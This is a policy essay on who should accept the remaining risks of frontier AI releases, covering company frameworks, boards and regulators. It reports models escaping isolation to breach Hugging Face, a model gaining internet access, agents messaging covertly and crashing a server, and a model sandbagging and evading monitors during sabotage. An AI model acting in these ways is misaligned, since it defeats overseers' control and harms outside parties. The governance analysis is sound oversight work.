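OpenAI's framework covers models that might help cause severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make an existing danger significantly worse, and must have safeguards before releasing it. It rates a model "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented danger, and must have safeguards during development as well.

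A decision on a release goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, the residual risk, and any notable limitations in the information.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or advise that the safeguards are not good enough.
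3. The chief executive or the designated person approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

An assurance deficit should appear among the limitations in the Safeguards Report, where the person accepting it can read about it. The advisers who might object to it are in a weak position, because the leadership appoints them for one-year terms and chooses their chair, who has the final say within the group. The leadership can also decide without them, because the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster".

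OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework* it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI also documents why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Anyone who reconsiders the decision later will therefore know what to watch for.

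Neither framework requires the chief executive to answer the advisers' objections before overruling them. If the group asked for another month of tests and the chief executive refused, the files would contain the request and a justification for release that might not mention it. A British nuclear licensee that rejected its committee's advice on a serious point would have to send its reasons to the regulator.

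Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar documents. The table uses the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as of 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment? | Staff | Staff | Staff, as a safety case |
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, and often outside experts when the stakes are high | Company councils, which may also approve |
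| Who approves? | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate" governance body |
| What happens to rejected advice? | OpenAI records the advice, but the leadership need not reply to it | The board and a trust that helps to choose it receive the feedback before release | No specific rule |

Anthropic's rule on feedback was the best of the three, because someone above the two executives could read an objection in time to act on it. Google DeepMind relies on councils, which makes it hardest to tell who accepted an assurance deficit. NASA avoids that problem by making one manager accountable.

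OpenAI wrote its 2025 rules mainly with releases in mind, but in 2026 its models caused harm while they were still in development. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release. Research models now train without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The two reviews bring the decision forward early enough that it can prevent harm during development, but OpenAI still makes it.

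### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tightened its rules after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target that company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

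The two-week training pause of August 2026 followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring every training and test run in which models used tools, and had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. Under the new rules, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This is a good rule for an assurance deficit because teams that are still unsure at the deadline have to stop.

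### The decision to release Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), before OpenAI had proof that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It treated missing evidence as a reason for more caution, as the American military does in its rule for unfinished software analysis.

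OpenAI's next steps are harder to reconcile with its framework. The 2025 version required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for one. OpenAI paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and wrote tougher requirements while that work went on. On 18 August it was still promising to revise the framework, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run it had paused.

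On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

The company can argue that its August requirements were the missing standards. But in that case, the leadership took 25 days to set the standards and decide whether Astra met them. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the leadership had written the standards to fit the safeguards.

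OpenAI had substantial evidence for releasing Astra. It built tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach and ran them without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model involved in the breach, tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

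OpenAI also published a serious doubt with the release on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

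OpenAI therefore knowingly accepted a residual assurance deficit. It deserves credit for publishing the deficit, whereas Boeing did not publish the test pilot's 10-second response. But the doubt weakens the rest of the evidence. Suppose OpenAI ran 300 of the tests based on the breach (an invented number) and Astra passed them all. By the rule of thumb used earlier for aircraft, Astra might still misbehave in up to about 1% of such situations. If Astra could recognise the tests and hide how it would otherwise behave, that limit would be too optimistic.

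OpenAI responds that the evasions happened largely because testers asked for them, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools. These are respectable reasons for accepting the doubt. Under the framework, the chief executive or somebody he designated accepted it, but the announcement doesn't name anyone.

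### The second pause and the staff

On 20 September, 17 days after the release, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Work resumed on 1 October. In August the company had described network controls designed so that no single compromise would give a model unauthorised internet access. Either more than one thing went wrong in September, or the controls did not work as intended, or OpenAI had not yet applied them everywhere.

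Both pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leadership will stop expensive work when it sees a problem, but weaker evidence that it can judge a doubt before anything goes wrong, since each came after a model had escaped.

Some of the people closest to the models are less confident than their employers that the models are safe. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and its own incidents and the Hugging Face breach support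 that claim.

A news story can't establish how widespread these doubts are, or whether they are right. The companies could find out cheaply with a survey like the one Boeing ran among the employees who acted for the FAA. They could survey their safety staff anonymously before each review and attach the answers to the safety case. A chief executive who then went ahead would at least know what the staff thought.

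### Knowledge, speed and control

The best argument for leaving the decision with the leadership is that nobody else knows as much about the system. The company chose the training methods, holds the unpublished results and can rerun a failure under different conditions. Outsiders start with much less knowledge, though they can learn some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, for example, describes letting several research groups examine its safeguards from inside.

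The developer's leadership does better than the other candidates on competence and access to information, but it doesn't necessarily do well. For a week, nobody at OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach, so nobody could have told the chief executive. Staff may also know about a gap when the chief executive doesn't, just as Boeing staff knew about one that the 737 MAX's chief project engineer did not.

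Speed is a good reason to let executives stop a model. An AI agent can do a lot of damage before an official can respond, and no public body is likely to match a 35-second halt. But a release can usually wait a few weeks, so speed is a much weaker reason to let executives alone decide to release a model. OpenAI would reply that delay also causes harm. It argues that defenders have a brief period in which to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally powerful tools. That argument supports giving defenders early access, as OpenAI did with Astra, more than it supports a general release.

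The leadership clearly has the power to stop, since it controls the computers and has used that control twice. Responsibility is also clear, at least on paper, because OpenAI's framework assigns it to one person. But naming someone is not enough to meet the criterion of accountability, and a company may be unable to pay for a disaster on the scale of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Who gains from going ahead?

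Suppose a company worth £500bn can earn an extra £0.8bn by releasing a model three months early. Doing so adds a 0.1% chance of £1tn of harm to other people. The chief executive owns 1% of the company. These figures are invented and leave out the benefit to customers.

| | Gain from early release | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | £0.8bn | £1bn | £0.2bn worse off |
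| The company | £0.8bn | £0.5bn | £0.3bn better off |
| The chief executive | £8m | £5m | £3m better off |

Bankruptcy caps the company's loss at £500bn. An executive who cares about strangers might still wait, and many of these executives say publicly that they are worried about what they are building. But the leadership fails the independence criterion, because saying no costs it money.

Competition makes this worse. If a rival is about to release a similar model, an executive can reasonably think that waiting would lose the company customers without protecting anyone. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

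Those conditions help, because two companies can't take turns relaxing their safeguards if each has to stay more careful than the other. But they let OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. Competition also influenced Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, the company dropped a promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, partly because its rivals would carry on, as *Time* reported.

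The leadership's weakest point is its standing to decide. A failure could harm people anywhere, and most of them have never agreed to let a chief executive in San Francisco decide for them. Customers have some say because they can leave, but a failure can also harm outsiders, as when Hugging Face suffered a break-in during another company's internal tests. Shareholders can replace a chief executive, but on the figures above they would welcome the early release.

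### A limit that rivals would share

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed a way to reduce the competitive pressure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they asked AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

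Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports Altman and Brockman's reasoning. Without shared rules, a cautious company falls behind, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If every developer has to stop at the same point, none of them loses customers by stopping. The argument holds if every developer takes part, but any developer that stays out of the agreement keeps the advantage, and gains more from it as the others slow down. Altman and Brockman also write that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among the leading companies could weaken both.

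A limit needs a measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and notes the probability it gives to each word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

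Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task such as breaking into computers without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a developer at the limit could make its model more dangerous while keeping the same perplexity.

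A limit would be easy to game. Developers normally want good scores, but under a limit they would want poor ones, and it isn't difficult to make a model slightly worse at predicting text. Kaplan's objections hold even though he has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic would have to obey the limit too, and in 2024 it made him its Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decided on its releases under the 2025 policy.

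### Who would judge the safeguards?

With a better measure, an outsider could run an agreed test to check whether a model was under the limit. Deciding whether a developer has enough safeguards to go past the limit is a judgement about an assurance deficit, and Altman and Brockman don't say who would make it. Constantin points out that they also don't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

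They do suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Astra shows how much the choice of judge would matter. Someone at OpenAI could look at the test results and say that monitoring still worked, because the model rarely misbehaved unless testers asked it to. The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed might well look at the same results and say that the company had already weakened an essential ability to monitor its models.

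If each company judged its own safeguards, the agreement would leave the decision with the executives who make it now. They would face less pressure from rivals who kept to the limit, but would still gain from exceeding it first. If the companies judged one another, each would have a reason to hold back a competitor, or to judge it leniently in the hope of being treated the same way. They would also have to show their rivals unreleased models and security weaknesses, which they would probably resist.

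Altman and Brockman accept that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This comes close to conceding that a chief executive lacks the authority to accept the largest assurance deficits. Executives would still make many decisions within the limit society sets, including when to stop a training run. But the decision to let a company exceed that limit would have to be made by someone who does not gain from it.

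## Should the developer's board decide?

A company's directors have the most direct power over its chief executive. They appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they can ask to see anything in the company. Most of them work elsewhere, so a late release does them little harm. A board can therefore refuse a release that the executives want, which is hard for anyone who reports to those executives.

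A board's legal power to remove a chief executive is much weaker if the engineers would leave too. OpenAI's board used that power, its strongest, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Piedmont Exedra reported that a director who had voted to dismiss him later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

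### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where the large AI developers are incorporated, owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Courts seldom second-guess honest business judgements, so a director can vote to delay a risky model because a disaster would ruin the company. Her legal position is weaker if the delay would protect strangers at the shareholders' expense.

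Directors must also make an honest effort to hear about serious dangers. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claim go ahead. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety, and had no system for managers to report on it. The judge had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing because shareholders bring such a case on the company's behalf.

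This duty gives a board good reason to set up a safety committee but less reason to make good decisions there. Directors who read about an assurance deficit, discuss it and accept it on poor grounds will probably have done what the law requires.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Altman sat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee until September 2024. When he left, the committee gained the power to delay a launch instead of only making recommendations, according to Fortune (2024).

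The committee's present legal basis dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The original nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require more safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Unlike Britain's railway regulator, the committee can therefore act on a doubt without first showing danger.

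The memorandum also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security issues. They must ignore the shareholders' financial interests. This rule is hard to enforce because it governs motives. A director who wants to please investors can say, and may well believe, that the public needs the model soon.

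OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is older than these commitments, leaves the final decision to the chief executive. CNMO, a Chinese technology news outlet, says the committee has the final say on releases, including Astra. Both can be right if the chief executive accepts the remaining doubt and the committee must then approve the release. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

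### Two formal delays

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The best evidence against him is the testimony that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, gave in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. Kolter said the committee had formally delayed models (Lopatto and Field, 2026). In the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also held up models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

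Those requests for data are close to what ACARP requires, since someone outside management found the evidence too thin and made the company get more. The testimony leaves out which models were late, by how long, and whether the extra evidence changed anything. The lack of resistance might mean that the executives respect the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything burdensome.

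According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, OpenAI's AI agents began exchanging messages on an improvised message board inside the company's systems on the day Kolter testified, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Staff noticed this in May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed a server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and testing resumed on 7 July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

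Directors can't ask about a danger that the staff haven't recognised. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then somebody knew enough to patch a server. The committee oversees development as well as release, so it had grounds to claim the decision to restart, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told it about the earlier failures. A simple rule requiring managers to tell the committee within a day about any model that escapes its test environment, and to restart the test only if the committee agrees, would help.

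An earlier OpenAI board also complained of learning things late. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that nobody notified the board before ChatGPT's release and that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern", according to Field and Lopatto (2026). Zilis has children with Musk and was not a neutral witness, but Helen Toner, who served on the same board, has given a similar account.

### Fifty hours

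Kolter also runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, Fortune (2025) noted, and the committee's other members are part-time too. He told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, which at 40 hours each is 8,000 hours a week. If five directors each spent ten hours on a release (invented figures, and fairly generous for people with other jobs), their 50 hours would equal about 0.6% of the safety staff's weekly hours. The directors have to rely on summaries, and people who report to the chief executive decide what goes into them.

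The committee needs its own staff more than it needs longer meetings. The memorandum requires the company to lend the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much that is, the nonprofit's board decides. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that anyone worked full-time on oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If he meant that literally, the committee will probably get few analysts.

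The directors are also less detached from the company than the legal structure suggests. The nonprofit can replace the company's directors, but when the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter. Page Hedley, a former employee, observed in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* that this overlap undermines the nonprofit's power. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

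The nonprofit also has a financial incentive to favor release. Its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so a release that raised the company's value by 1% would give it about $2 billion more to spend on curing diseases and its other causes. The duty to consider only the mission does not remove this incentive, because grants serve the mission too.

### A director who thinks the risk is too high

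Both states gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) would allow a newcomer to fill the seat, but California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, so appointing a newcomer might satisfy Delaware but not California.

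On 9 September 2026, six days after the release of Astra, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, and few company directors could judge a safety argument about AI as well as he can. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

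If such a catastrophe had only a one in ten chance of killing any given person, his estimate would imply an annual risk of death of 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004, or one in 250. That is 40 times the most HSE would normally tolerate for a member of the public. Christiano stresses that his numbers express subjective beliefs, and they cover every developer, so they are not estimates of the risk from one OpenAI model.

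They still put a director in an awkward position. If he vetoes everything OpenAI proposes, a rival's model might cause the catastrophe anyway. If he instead works to make each release safer, he takes part in decisions to go ahead despite a risk he considers too high overall. Christiano chose to join because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk, which is a respectable choice. But he also believes that reducing it to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, which no company's board can provide.

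### Anthropic's trust and Alphabet's shareholders

Anthropic lets outsiders choose some of its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of stock that lets them elect part of the board. The number of seats they fill was designed to grow over time to a majority. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both men know how to run a large company, but neither is known for work in AI safety.

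The trust has no vote on a release. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the trustees saw internal feedback before a release and had to be consulted about changes to the policy, but two executives decided whether to release a model. A trustee who read an alarming objection could warn the directors or, more slowly, help to replace some of them. These options suit a gradual loss of confidence in the management, but they work poorly when the doubt is about a model due for release within days.

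Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. As directors of a public benefit corporation, its board members must still balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The sale puts more pressure on them, because the share price now shows within minutes how investors judge a delay, and far more shareholders can sue. But the listing also has a benefit, since a listed company must disclose its material risks, so an executive who plays down a model's dangers may be breaking the law by misleading investors.

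The trust's original terms let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the listing, the trust's independence depends partly on people who bought shares to make money. However, such a majority may be harder to assemble among thousands of investors than it was among a few large ones.

Google DeepMind has no comparable body. It belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half of the shareholders' votes.

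| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | The nonprofit's board | The trust and other shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders |
| What may the directors weigh on safety? | Only the mission | Profit, the public purpose and the people affected | The interests of the company and its shareholders |
| Who above management can stop a release? | The Safety and Security Committee | The board | Alphabet's board |

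Alphabet's directors can legally halt a release, as Anthropic's can, and advertising revenue gives them less need to hurry. But they oversee a search engine, a video site and a fleet of driverless taxis, which leaves them less time to consider one model's untested behaviour.

### Does the board hear bad news?

On 8 October 2026, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed around the start of that month published their letter about monitoring, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. According to Korbak and colleagues, Jasmine Wang had helped to lead the company's safety-case programme, and Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had also studied why models like Astra were harder to monitor, and OpenAI accepted that doubt about monitoring when it released Astra. A director with questions about that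 decision would have wanted to talk to them.

The two sides disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation investigating the breach. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Wang wrote that the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She wrote that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

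OpenAI said publicly that a thorough investigation had found that the researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company did not publish the details. An employer can have good reasons for withholding them, but without them an outsider cannot tell who is right.

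The letter is not evidence that the committee ignored a warning. None of its three signatories describes taking a concern to the committee without result. Balesni had discussed his monitoring work with board members, so directors had at least one source below the executives. Any damage will come later. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

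Suppose ten employees know about a gap, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to a director. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one mentions it falls to 40%. These numbers are invented, but the effect depends only on what the remaining staff believe about the dismissals, not on whether they were fair.

The committee could protect its sources by interviewing every safety employee who leaves and reviewing any decision to dismiss a safety employee before it takes effect. It had a particular interest in these three cases because OpenAI had assigned it to oversee the Hugging Face investigation.

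### A veto or a signature?

OpenAI's committee comes closer to meeting the power-to-stop criterion than any of the other five criteria for an acceptor. Christiano's arrival makes the committee more competent, but its information is still only as good as what staff and executives pass on. Accountability is weak because directors seldom bear the consequences of their mistakes and a committee spreads the blame among several people. To avoid spreading blame this way, NASA requires one manager to answer for each accepted risk.

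OpenAI's structure has an unusual advantage on standing, because an elected official can go to court on behalf of the people exposed to the risk. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". But only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect her.

Most of these weaknesses matter less if the board can veto a release than if it has to accept the remaining doubts itself. A director needs to find only one serious doubt that the company cannot answer to refuse a release, but to accept the remaining doubts she has to be satisfied with the whole case and have some idea of what its writers left out, and ten hours' reading won't give her that. If the board did the accepting, nobody else inside the company could check the decision, and a chief executive could say afterwards that the directors had approved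 everything.

A veto may go unused because directors who don't object may not have looked at the deficits, just as the FAA can approve an aircraft system without reading its list of open problems. OpenAI's approval right is better designed, because a release should not go ahead until the committee agrees. It is still a veto, since the committee can withhold its agreement but cannot order a release. It lacks a record of which deficits the committee considered and what it asked about each one. With that record, the chief executive would still sign for the deficits, and the directors would sign to confirm that they had examined them and did not object.

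## Should a government body decide?

In Britain, the European Union and the United States, developers decide for themselves whether to release a frontier AI model. No public body has to approve the release first, and the state can only object once the developer has decided. Officials can test some models and penalise some developers, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. The table shows what five authorities can do under the law as of December 2026.

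| Authority | Test a model? | Demand documents? | Fine a developer? | Stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | If the developer agrees | No | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | If the developer agrees | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Yes |
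| California's Attorney General, under SB 53 and older laws | No | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court, up to $1m per violation of SB 53 | Only through a court |
| New York's Attorney General and financial regulator, under the RAISE Act from January 2027 | No | Yes | Through a court, up to $1m, or $3m for later violations | Only through a court |

### Testing by agreement

AISI is part of a government department and has no statutory powers. It tests the models that developers choose to share. CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, works similarly. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, every major American developer takes part, and CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Developers sometimes share versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can look for national security risks. CAISI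 therefore has good access, but it can't make a developer wait for the results or act on them.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that built on this arrangement. Developers may choose to give the government early access to the most capable models. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the procedures behind it, including a review period before release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that officials decide which models qualify by testing their cyber abilities against a classified benchmark. Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game, but it also prevents the public from finding out which doubts the officials considered.

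### How Washington stopped a model anyway

The American government can stop a model through export controls, although Congress did not design them for AI safety. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for broad use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), an export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, noted that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers instead of separating customers by nationality.

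Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access about two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent that time working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

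The government was able to act on a doubt without proving that the model was dangerous, and a regulator needs that power when evidence is missing. But export law governs who may have a technology, and it gave Anthropic no safety standard to meet. An outsider can't tell whether the government lifted the controls because it had better evidence or because it had made a deal.

### Who accepts the risk under the EU code?

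The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show how it does so.

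The code contains an explicit step for accepting risk:

1. The developer writes its own criteria. For each serious risk it normally defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains how the tiers determine what is acceptable.
2. It assesses the model against the criteria and adds a safety margin.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again.
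4. It sends the AI Office a report, normally by the time of release, that justifies the decision, describes how the company made it and lists conditions in which the justification would fail.

The developer therefore sets the criteria and also determines that it has met them. The safety margin, which the developer chooses too, is the part that deals with assurance deficits, because it has to allow for weak tests, later improvements in what the model can do, and people getting round the safeguards. Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a test of hacking skill. A new model scores 50%, but better tools might add another 15 points. If the company has set a margin of 15 points, it should treat the model as dangerous already, but if it has set a margin of five, it can go ahead.

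OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows this pattern. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Both are good rules, but the framework gives no figure for the margin.

If the AI Office disagrees with a developer, it can demand documents. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must provide access. The Office doesn't have to demonstrate a substantial danger first. The Commission can require extra safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the Union. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

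On paper, these are the strongest powers in the table, but the office is likely to use them late. The code sets no waiting period, so a model could go on sale the day after the office receives a report on it. No one can recall a model once the public has downloaded its files.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. The legislature largely let the companies decide what goes in the framework.

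Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The narrower law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face breach, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. One likely reason is that SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the breach hurt nobody. This definition suits a law about disasters, but it excludes many near misses from which officials could learn.

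New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed a RAISE Act that banned unreasonably risky releases, but the governor negotiated a version closer to California's. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Neither state will have officials decide whether a developer's remaining doubts are acceptable.

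### The Midas Project's allegation

One public test of SB 53 came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The question was whether OpenAI had carried out its own acceptance step. OpenAI had said in its framework that it would place each new model in one of three tiers for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

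OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But that framework has no separate category for loss of control, the Midas Project's main concern. The complaint was the watchdog's second of this kind. Fortune (2026) had reported in February that OpenAI rejected an earlier allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

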